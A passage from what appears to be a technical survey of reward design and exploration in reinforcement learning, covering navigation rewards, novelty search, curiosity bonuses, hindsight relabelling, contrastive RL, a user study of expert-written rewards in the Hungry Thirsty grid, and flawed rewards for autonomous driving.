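Li and colleagues' full system, HRNav, also has a planner, a model that interprets images and text. Every 15 steps, it gives the agent a short instruction, such as to go through a door. The planner improved efficiency by 2.7 points, about half the gain from changing the reward. The smaller gain makes sense if the agent often wanders because the reward allows it. But the planner addresses the other cause of wandering, which is that the agent doesn't know where to look.

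The next table compares HRNav with ZER and REGNav, a 2025 system that takes into account which room each image shows. All three trained on Gibson buildings. Each entry gives success, then path efficiency.

| Test buildings | ZER (2022) | REGNav (2025) | HRNav (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson | not listed | 92.9% / 67.1% | 94.0% / 71.2% |
| Matterport3D | 14.6% / 10.8% | 78.0% / 50.2% | 81.4% / 56.3% |
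| HM3D | 9.6% / 6.3% | 75.2% / 44.0% | 80.0% / 49.3% |

HRNav and ZER share the same basic reward, and the new penalties added less than one point of success on Gibson. Most of the rise in success since 2022 must therefore come from better image processing and planning. The Gibson trips are also short, with goals at most 10 metres away, and HRNav's success falls to 87 per cent when the goal is between 5 and 10 metres away.

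### What the distance leaves out

A shortest-path reward requires a map. A simulator already has one, but someone training a robot in a real building has to scan the building first. Each new goal also requires a new distance calculation. Luo and Cai consider it impractical to store a separate graph for every goal, and they leave randomly placed goals as an open problem. After training, the agent can navigate without the map. Zhang and colleagues' drone flew more than 35 metres through a real forest at an average of 7 metres per second, using its onboard camera to avoid the trees.

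Shortest-path distance also ignores how the robot moves. A drone hovering 10 metres from the goal has the same distance as one at the same spot flying towards a tree at 9 metres per second. The ideal potential, the best return the agent can still get, would be much lower for the second drone. Body shape matters too. Li and colleagues note that their simulator doesn't fully model their four-legged robot, whose hind legs may scrape against furniture when it passes close by.

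Risk is missing as well, because the shortest way around an obstacle touches its corner. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a safety reward based on b, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin:

clip( (rate of change of b) + c × b, −2, 0 )

With c = 1, a drone 1 metre outside the margin can approach the obstacle at up to 1 metre per second without a penalty. At 2 metres per second it loses 1 per step, and from 3 metres per second it loses the maximum of 2. The drone can still use a narrow gap if it slows down. In a separate test at 5 metres per second, the speed-dependent penalty gave 92.5 per cent success. Penalising the drone for coming within a wider fixed margin gave 87 per cent, because a wider margin closes off narrow gaps.

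In the main test, the safety reward raised success from 68 to 94 per cent at 5 metres per second but lowered it from 44 to 37 per cent at 9 metres per second. Zhang and colleagues suggest that at high speed small control errors matter too much for an agent to learn the limits from rewards alone. They therefore add a filter during flight that makes the smallest change needed to any command that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. With both the reward and the filter, success reached 100 per cent at 5 metres per second and 47.5 per cent at 9.

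A map of walls also doesn't show people or anything else that moves. Zhang and colleagues trained their drone only in static scenes. It then succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles, failing mostly when an obstacle approached from outside the camera's view. In all ten real flights, it avoided an obstacle moving at 0.5 metres per second. Moving among people takes more than avoiding collisions, but the standard indoor reward gives a robot slightly more reward for cutting between two people in conversation than for going around them, because the direct route takes fewer steps.

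## Mazes solved without a distance reward

A designer who has no map of the walls can leave the distance to the goal out of the reward. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tried this in two mazes with dead ends close to the goal.

The simulated robot has six sensors that measure the distance to obstacles and four that show the rough direction of the goal. A small neural network steers it. The networks learn by artificial evolution instead of gradients. A program keeps a population of 250 networks, scores each on a run through the maze, and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering the best scorers. The first networks are very simple, and later ones gain connections.

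In the standard version, a network scores higher the closer its robot ends to the goal in a straight line. This is much like the reward in the point maze of Trott and colleagues. The alternative, novelty search, scores a network by how far its robot ended from where other robots ended:

1. Reduce each run to a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers. Here it is the robot's final position, x.
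2. Find the k nearest final positions, μ₁ to μₖ, among the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
3. Calculate the novelty score, ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the robot to the archive.
5. Make new networks from those with the highest scores, and repeat.

In the mazes, dist is the squared straight-line distance. With k = 3, a robot that stops in a dead end where its nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 2 units away scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that stops in an empty corridor where its nearest neighbours are 10, 10 and 20 units away scores (100 + 100 + 400)/3 = 200, even if it is much farther from the goal. The archive lowers the scores of robots that return to places the population has already left. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it can stop the search.

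The table shows how many runs solved each maze. The last column is for the hard maze with two outer walls removed.

| Networks selected for | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. The versions differed only in the score they used, so the distance measure caused the failures. Lehman and Stanley call such a measure deceptive because it leads the search the wrong way. The result also shows that a dead end can trap a learner that doesn't use gradients.

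Novelty search has limits in harder mazes too. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), selecting for closeness to the goal never solved the maze in 100 runs, while novelty search solved it in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from what would be predicted from recent generations, solved it in 67.

### When there are too many new things to do

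Lehman and Stanley argue that there are far fewer behaviours than networks, in reply to the objection that there may be endlessly many new behaviours, nearly all of them useless. Countless networks drive into the same corner, and they all count as one behaviour. Walls and physics also limit which behaviours are possible. Evolution starts with simple networks, so simple behaviours tend to appear before chaotic ones.

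To test this reply, they recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently and was not significantly slower. But the maze was closed, so the longer descriptor distinguished more routes without expanding the area the robot could reach.

The open maze is a better test of the objection, and novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could always end somewhere new by leaving the maze and driving in a slightly different direction. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search needs some limit on the possible behaviours, though they point out that selecting for closeness to the goal did no better.

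The choice of descriptor also matters. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs when the descriptor was only the robot's distance from the goal. A robot at the start of a promising corridor has the same descriptor as one in a dead end at the same distance, so the search does not favor the one in the corridor.

### Rewards for surprise

Novelty search scores a whole run, but a reinforcement-learning agent can instead receive a bonus at each step for reaching something unfamiliar. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), the agent trains a model to predict the result of each action, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. The error is close to zero in a corridor the agent knows well and large around an unexplored corner.

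The bonus gives the agent something to learn from on a plateau, before it has ever reached the goal. A large enough bonus can also get the agent out of a local optimum. In the earlier dead-end example, walking one leg and stopping yields 1 less reward than staying put, so a bonus above 1 for that leg makes leaving worthwhile.

The bonus can mislead the agent if something remains unpredictable. The model therefore predicts features rather than raw images. A second network learns these features by working out which action the agent took between two views. Leaves moving in the wind don't help it identify the action, so the features can omit them. But if the agent can press a button that changes a screen at random, the screen does depend on its action, and the agent can keep earning a bonus indefinitely by pressing the button.

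Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation in 2018. One network has fixed random weights and turns each view into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the views the agent has seen, and its error is the bonus. Because neither network has to predict the next view, a random switch between two familiar views produces almost no bonus. A screen showing static can still produce one because every image is new.

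Neither bonus is a difference in potential, so each can change which policy is best while it lasts. Either bonus can also fade too early. Suppose the agent passes a side corridor on its way to another unexplored area. By the time it has explored that area, the way back to the corridor is familiar and gives no bonus, so the agent may never return.

Curiosity bonuses did much worse than Sibling Rivalry in the point maze, and they also failed in a much longer task where a simulated agent has to stack eight cubes. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither curiosity nor random network distillation succeeded there even once in a billion steps.

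### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, keeps a list of places and how to reach them, so the agent can return to a side corridor it would otherwise forget. It groups similar states into cells, picks a promising cell from the list, returns the agent there, and lets it explore. It then adds any new cells to the list and repeats.

Returning first helps on a plateau because random moves from a fixed start make slow progress. If an agent moves forward or back at random in a long corridor for 324 moves, the farthest cell it reaches is, on average, about 14 cells ahead of its start. An agent that resumes from its farthest cell after each round of 324 moves covers 100 cells in about seven rounds, while one that restarts from the beginning each time has almost no chance of getting that far. The list also helps with local optima, because it keeps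 cells far from the goal as places to explore from.

In a simulator, the program can restore a saved state or replay the recorded actions. On a real floor, wheel slip would soon make the replay inaccurate, so the agent needs a policy that can find its way back. Grouping positions into cells can also distort the search. If one cell covers both sides of a thin wall, the program may treat the far side as visited when the agent has only seen the near side.

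### Learning from the wrong destination

A policy that can return to any chosen cell needs the destination as an input. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes that giving such an agent many different goals itself encourages exploration. Having the goal as an input also lets the agent learn from failure, as Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) showed in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Their method stores each run twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the agent reached.

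Suppose the goal is cell (6, 6), and the reward is 0 for a move that ends at the goal and −1 for any other. The agent makes three moves and runs out of time at (2, 1).

| Move | Reward with goal (6, 6) | Reward with goal (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) to (2, 1) | −1 | 0 |

All three moves look equally bad under the original goal, but the run counts as a success under the new goal of reaching (2, 1). The value estimates for the new goal become 0 for the last move, −1 for the one before it and about −2 for the first. The moves lead to the same cells whatever the goal is, so the program only has to recalculate the rewards. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from moves the agent made while pursuing a different goal. Q-learning can do this, but PPO needs rollouts from its current policy.

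*Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) lists three alternatives to the final state as the new goal: a state from later in the run, any state from the run, or any state the agent has ever visited. If the new goal is a later state, even the first move above can count as a success, with (1, 0) as the goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the idea on a puzzle where the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target row of n bits. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so the agent would almost never hit the target by chance. DQN alone solved the puzzle for rows of up to 13 bits, and DQN with relabelling solved it for up to 50.

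Relabelling removes the plateau for nearby goals, but the agent may still fail to reach the distant goal. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the method still depends on random exploration reaching the real goal, which becomes exponentially less likely with distance. Until that happens, the network has to generalize from closer goals. If most of these lie across open floor, the agent may learn to head straight for any goal, which leads it into the same dead end as a reward based on straight-line distance.

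### A learned measure of what comes next

Contrastive reinforcement learning also learns from the places an agent happens to reach, but it needs no reward. It trains a critic on a multiple-choice question: given a state and an action, which of these N states came later in the same run? One network turns the state and action into a vector φ(s, a), another turns each candidate state g into a vector ψ(g), and the score is their dot product. After ideal training,

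φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g soon after s, a) / P(g) ]

up to a constant. If g follows a particular move 2 per cent of the time and appears 0.5 per cent of the time overall, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for its goal. A place just behind a wall rarely comes soon after the agent's present position, so it should score low even though it is close in a straight line.

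In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) trained an agent on a single goal at the far end of a spiral maze. A random policy never reached it in 400,000 episodes. The agent, which used contrastive reinforcement learning, first reached it after 11,724 episodes on average and then did so reliably. A standard algorithm rarely succeeded with either a distance reward or hindsight relabelling. Training on the single hard goal also worked better than training on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by a person.

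Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the agent explored so well. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the exploration to the similarity between each state's vector and the goal's, ψ(s) · ψ(g). Under an assumption about how training aligns the vectors, they prove that the policy maximises the discounted sum of this similarity, so the similarity works like a reward.

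At first all the vectors are nearly the same, so every place resembles the goal. Training removes what the vectors have in common from the states the agent visits, because it doesn't help the critic tell states apart. Those states stop resembling the goal, and the agent moves on to places it hasn't visited. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to the goal, and the agent repeats that route. This gives the agent a signal on a plateau and gradually makes a dead end less attractive, much like the anti-goal in Sibling Rivalry.

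The similarity can also send the agent to the wrong place. Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of floor in one room the same vector as the goal. The agent often detoured through the patch, even on runs that reached the real goal. When Liu and colleagues set an unreachable goal, the agent appeared to head towards it and then got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored.

Recorded runs can mislead the critic in another way. In *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the demonstrations include a short route that is safe only some of the time, and the learner can't detect when. Moves along this route almost always led to the goal in the demonstrations, so the critic overvalues them.

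### Deeper networks and longer mazes

A contrastive critic can still rely on straight-line distance if its network is too simple. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with 4 and 64 layers on a simulated four-legged ant. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000 per episode, that the ant spent near the goal.

| Maze | 4 layers | 64 layers |
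|---|---|---|
| U4 | 11.4 | 286 |
| U5 | 0.97 | 61 |
| Big | 61 | 441 |
| Hardest | 215 | 387 |

In the U4 maze, the ant must first move away from the goal. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places near the start, which are close to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall. The 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor.

Deeper networks also collected better data. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same recorded experience. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the experience came from a deep network, but both did poorly when it came from a shallow one. A deep network therefore can't make up for parts of the maze missing from its data.

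The extra layers increased training time in the U4 maze from 2 hours to 11.4. Depth also changed how some agents solved the task. With 256 layers, a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze learned to throw itself over the wall. This counts as success because the measure is time spent near the goal, but a designer who wanted the humanoid to walk around the wall would have to include that requirement in the reward.

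Building known properties of travel time into the network can also improve a learned distance. Going from A to C takes at most as long as going from A to B and then from B to C. The time can differ by direction, as when dropping off a ledge is quicker than climbing back. A distance with these properties is a quasimetric. If the network estimates 10 steps from A to B and 15 from B to C, it can't estimate more than 25 from A to C, even if the agent has never made the whole trip.

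In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding layers also helped a contrastive method with a quasimetric network, but that method did poorly in the U5 maze. Another quasimetric method did not improve with more layers. Giving a network the right constraints evidently doesn't make the distances easy to learn.

Park and colleagues' method, C-Slerp, uses the contrastive vectors to plan waypoints. It places every state on a sphere and puts the waypoints along the arc between the agent's position and the goal. In the simplest case, if the agent and goal are 90 degrees apart, two waypoints lie at 30 and 60 degrees. A learned rotation adjusts the waypoints for trips that are easier in one direction than the other. The agent then heads for the farthest waypoint that the critic rates as reachable, and replans every few steps.

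The number of waypoints depends on how far away the goal seems. Fixing the number gave worse final results in the U5 maze. In a separate test on two mazes, Park and colleagues gave the ant only one goal per maze, at the farthest point. C-Slerp had the highest success rate, and three of the five other methods never succeeded. However, C-Slerp needs a great deal of experience, and they tested it only in simulation, with exact positions instead of camera images.

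### Starting next to the goal

A reverse curriculum leaves the reward sparse and changes where episodes begin. In the version Florensa and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent first starts beside the goal, where even random moves often succeed. The program then finds new starting points by taking random walks from the current ones, and keeps those from which the agent succeeds sometimes but not always, for example between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. As the agent improves, the starting points move back towards the real start.

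In the earlier chain of about 600 states, one action in four is useful. An agent that already knows the route from one state to the goal needs about four tries to find the right action in the state before it. The whole chain therefore takes about 2,400 tries, plus the repetition needed to learn each action. Starting near the goal also gets the agent past the earlier dead end, as spreading the starting points along the route did.

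Andrychowicz and colleagues used a simple form of this idea with a robot arm that had to lift a box. They couldn't train the arm from scratch, so they began half of the episodes with the box already in its gripper. They later found that starting with the box in the gripper was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air, because the targets on the table gave the arm easier goals to begin with.

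The designer must know at least one state that counts as success and be able to place the agent wherever the curriculum requires, which is hard with a real robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that hindsight relabelling doesn't need this control over starting points.

Random walks from the goal must also be able to reach the real start, which is easiest when the agent can undo its moves. *Back-stepping Experience Replay with Application to Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on a similar property for backward exploration, and first tests its method on the bit-flipping puzzle, where repeating a move undoes it. In a maze where the robot must jump off a ledge to reach the goal and can't climb back up, random walks from the goal will never reach the start.

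## Thirty experts write a reward for a small grid

The methods in the last section mostly do without a dense reward, but many designers write one and adjust it until the agent behaves as intended. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies how well this works, using a task so small that a computer can calculate the best policy for any reward.

The Hungry Thirsty task takes place on a 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 grid with some walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating satisfies hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which then returns with 10 per cent probability at each step. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger, so a good agent drinks, walks to the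 food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

A designer writes the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

At every step the agent receives the number that matches its state. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is the task metric itself.

### A reward for staying at the water

One participant, P25, thought it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and more important to avoid thirst than hunger. P25 submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

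The table shows why, for a layout where the food is 9 steps from the water. In this example, a lucky agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, eats for 10 steps, the average, and is thirsty after the tenth meal. The table ignores discounting and assumes that an agent drinking at every step never gets thirsty. It also includes the reward of another participant, P23, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0].

| Part of the trip | Steps | P25's reward | P23's reward | Task metric |
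|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | +2.70 | +4.50 | 0 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | +8.65 | +9.50 | 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9.00 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Drink | 1 | +0.30 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Whole trip | 29 | +2.65 | +14.05 | 10 |
| Drinking for 29 steps instead | 29 | +8.70 | +14.50 | 0 |

Under P25's reward, the agent loses more by walking back thirsty than it gains by eating. Most trips are worse than this one, since the agent has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. Changing the 0.3 to 0 would not fix the reward in this layout, because even this lucky trip would then total −0.35, still less than the 0 for drinking.

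P23's reward narrowly fails when the food is 9 steps away, but it works when the food is close. At 3 steps, eating earns about 0.62 per step on average, including unlucky trips, compared with 0.50 for drinking. A designer who tested this reward only in the easy layouts would miss the failure.

### How the participants did

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, twelve were master's students or advanced undergraduates, and one was a postdoctoral researcher. All had research experience in reinforcement learning or had passed a class that covered the subject in depth. In a one-hour session, each chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train several agents before submitting their best combination. Food and water moved to new random corners for each agent, and the reward had to work in all twelve layouts.

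Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, which calculates an optimal policy from the known rules of the grid. A reward passed in a given layout if its optimal policy scored as well on the task metric as the optimal policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Value iteration doesn't learn by trial and error, so a failure here must come from a flaw in the reward itself rather than from a local optimum or a plateau.

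Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53 per cent) had therefore written a reward with a misspecified optimum in at least some layouts. Some of them may never have seen the harder, opposite-corner layouts. These make up a third of all layouts, so someone who trained only the required three agents had about a 30 per cent chance of missing them.

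All but one of the participants (97 per cent) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. They had a reason to try it, because the designers of the ten best agents won a $10 bonus and the contest ranked agents by cumulative performance, which probably favoured fast learning.

Practitioners outside the laboratory also commonly edit rewards because learning is slow. In Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 practitioners, mentioned earlier, 13 had changed their latest reward because the agent had stopped improving before it performed well enough. Seven had changed it because the agent had found a loophole.

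### Scoring states instead of adding up rewards

The participants spoke aloud as they worked, and Booth and colleagues sorted their remarks into themes. Most participants (83 per cent) rated how good or bad each state was and used that rating as its reward. One, P28, said of the thirsty-only state, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

A learning algorithm adds these numbers up, so a mildly good state the agent can stay in for ever may be worth more than a very good one it can reach only through bad ones. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned this. P5 realised that the agent would be penalised all the way back to the water. P23 pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, yet gave that state a reward of 0.5.

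Booth and colleagues consider this short-sighted view of reward the main cause of the invalid rewards. They base this on what participants said and did not run an experiment that changed how participants approached the task. At least nine participants scored states and still submitted rewards that passed everywhere, since 25 of the 30 scored states and 14 submitted such rewards.

A score for how good each state is would work well as a potential. If P25 had used the same four numbers as potentials and added the resulting shaping reward to the task metric, the round trip would have earned 10 and drinking 0 without discounting, as in the last column of the table.

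### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can be valid and still work well only with a particular learning set-up, meaning an algorithm, its settings and the environment. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but predicts new data badly. A reward r₁ is overfitted to a set-up D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

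M is the average task metric of agents trained with a given reward, and D is a wider range of set-ups. The reward r₁ does better than r₂ in its own set-up but worse overall.

To see how common this is, they let each of the four numbers take nine values from −1 to 1. They dropped combinations that plainly favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. For each reward they trained ten Q-learning agents over 2,000 episodes, and they ranked the rewards by the task metric summed over training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

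| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

The measure is Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.12 means the two rankings order about 56 per cent of pairs the same way, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

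The discount factor can also change which policy is optimal, as in the four-state loop, so the first three comparisons mix two effects. The learning rate can't change the optimal policy, yet its correlation is just as low. Chance differences between training runs also lower the correlations, since each reward had only ten agents.

Booth and colleagues therefore retested the most extreme cases with 1,000 agents each. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 6 steps without hunger per episode when the discount factor was 0.99 and about 47 when it was 0.8. A likely reason is that an endless series of −1 rewards is worth −100 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only −5 at 0.8, so if the agent's value estimates start near zero, they have much further to move at 0.99.

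The best reward for a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. It depends only on hunger, so it is a rescaled version of the task metric. When retested, it also beat the rewards that had come first for the other two discount factors. But with the higher learning rate, agents trained with it were not hungry for about 27 steps per episode, compared with 38 for the best reward at that rate.

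How well a reward worked also depended on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues used 107 of the participants' rewards, all valid in easy layouts, to compare Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: PPO, A2C (another policy-gradient method) and DDQN (a variant of DQN). The rank correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN averaged 46 steps without hunger per episode and A2C almost none. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed, with DDQN averaging about 28 steps and A2C about 3. PPO and A2C did best with [0, 0, 1, 1].

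Participants also tended to pick rewards that did poorly with other algorithms. Booth and colleagues trained PPO, A2C and DDQN on every reward tried by the 22 people who had tested several and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), a rejected reward beat the submitted one by at least 4 steps without hunger per episode with at least one algorithm. P20, for example, rejected a reward that gave about 28 such steps with DDQN and submitted one that gave 0.2.

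This is a loose test for overfitting, because a loss with one of the three algorithms is enough. It also doesn't check whether the submitted reward was better in the participant's own set-up, which the definition requires. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over all three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46 per cent) had overfitted.

They recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers can then tune the second version freely and still compare algorithms fairly on the first. They also see the invalid rewards as a reason to treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a full description of it.

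### The same problem in larger tasks

Booth and colleagues studied only one small task, and almost all their participants were students. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found a similar dependence in Lunar Lander, a standard test where a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad. They trained PPO with combinations of 100 values of a reward weight and 100 values of an algorithm setting. The best weight for distance to the pad changed a lot with the settings, while the weight for tilting hardly mattered.

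They then let a search program tune the reward weights, the settings or both. For a simulated humanoid that had to walk as far as possible, PPO scored 4,464 with tuned weights, 4,826 with tuned settings and 5,433 with both. Tuning both together significantly improved results in two of four tasks and roughly matched the best alternative in the others. Dierkes and colleagues recommend joint tuning as standard practice. It is a good way to get a working agent, but the resulting reward may be overfitted in Booth and colleagues' sense, which would make it a poor basis for comparing algorithms.

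In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) kept PPO's settings fixed and tested nine training signals. Their agents had to find sequences of actions that achieve a list of subgoals, in nine kinds of problem from a 2023 planning competition. The table gives the average share of problems solved for seven of the signals.

| Training signal | Solved |
|---|---|
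| Subgoals achieved at the end, plus a potential | 41.6% |
| Subgoals achieved at the end | 40.4% |
| Change in subgoals at each step | 39.5% |
| The same, plus a small preference for shorter plans | 38.9% |
| New best number of subgoals only | 32.6% |
| Percentage change in subgoals | 28.1% |
| Preferences between pairs of runs | 23.5% |

The potential was a standard estimate of the remaining cost. It raised the average by about one percentage point over the sparse reward but often led to longer plans. In the transport problems, rewarding the agent only when it beat its previous best number of subgoals cut the share solved from 71 to 31 per cent. Luo and Cai rewarded new progress in their mazes in much the same way.

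The signal that favored shorter plans was meant to rank runs as planners do, by subgoals first and length second. It did slightly worse than the plain sparse reward, so a reward that ranks runs sensibly isn't necessarily easier to learn from. Each result is an average of only three runs, and Booth and colleagues' findings suggest that the order of the rewards could change with different PPO settings.

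### Helping people write better rewards

People without training in AI can write correct rewards when the task is simple enough. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people videos of a robot or self-driving car and asked them to specify the behaviour, either as a goal, which was a list of facts that should hold at the end, or as a table of rewards. About 47 per cent of the rewards were correct, but only 18 per cent of the goals were. Many people listed facts that were true only along the way, such as the robot holding a suitcase it later put down. When new videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, 73 per cent of goals and 67 per cent of rewards were correct.

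These tasks had no chance events, and the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop. Nobody could make P25's mistake of rewarding a state the agent can stay in forever, so we can learn little from the results about how non-experts would do in Hungry Thirsty.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, returned to the Hungry Thirsty grid with a tool that checks a reward before any training. An expert ranks some recorded runs from best to worst. The tool ranks the same runs by their return under the proposed reward and reports Kendall's correlation between the two rankings. With four runs there are six pairs, so a reward that reverses one pair scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A reward like P25's would score lower for ranking a run spent drinking above one spent eating.

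Eleven practitioners used the tool to choose between pairs of rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the score and 93 per cent with it. However, the "expert" ranking in this test came from the task metric, whereas a real expert's ranking would contain mistakes.

A harder test followed in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), where 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. This time a person had compared the recorded runs. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts for the six designers who saw the score and in 20 per cent for the five who did not. These groups are small, and the lower figure would result if one designer's reward succeeded every time and the other four never did. Designers who saw the score still adjusted their weights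 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who did not.

Language models can now do much of this adjusting, but it's still unclear how best to revise a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 design choices for such systems and found that only four clearly helped.

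## Driving and mobile robots: rewards with many terms

The Hungry Thirsty reward had only four numbers, and most of the experts still got it wrong in some layouts. A reward for driving has to combine more things, measured in different units. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car.

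An agent has no incentive to pursue a goal that its reward leaves out. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and names nine publications whose rewards have no comfort term. A car trained with such a reward may brake and swerve hard because the reward doesn't penalize the discomfort this causes.

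Even a single term can be hard to define. Suppose progress is the share of the route the car completes. One taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Legal penalties are also hard to define, because they include fines, time lost in court and sometimes prison.

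Designers usually multiply each term by a weight and add up the results, so the weights determine how much of one term offsets another. In the reward that came with the driving simulator CARLA, as Knox and colleagues describe it, a metre of progress adds 1, moving fully into the oncoming lane subtracts 2, and total collision damage subtracts 0.00002. Just 0.02 millimetres of progress therefore offsets the penalty for wrecking the car. Nearly all of the incentive to avoid a crash comes from the reward the car loses when the crash ends its trip.

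### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can make without training an agent, or by looking at one already trained.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless |
| Preference order | People agree that one trip is better, but the other has the higher return |
| Indifference points | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would not accept |
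| Learnable loopholes | A trained agent behaves badly in a way that raises its return |
| Missing attributes | Something that matters has no term |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the agent did well |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits the reward, discount factor, time step or rules for ending an episode |

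Failing one of the first four means that the reward is flawed. Failing one of the others is a warning.

They applied the checks to the 19 driving papers mentioned earlier, 13 of which used shaping. Some of these rewards, for example, penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. They studied the rewards from ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. Only one of the ten papers had described its learning problem completely. Eight teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, which had worked very badly for the experts in Hungry Thirsty.

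### Driving until the crash

The second check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

One of the seven is the reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used in 2019 for driving through a roundabout. At its best speed, 5 metres per second, the car earns 5 every tenth of a second. It pays 0.1 for each of those time steps, 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving its lane. Knox and colleagues assume a route of 125 metres and a time limit of 50 seconds, and leave out discounting:

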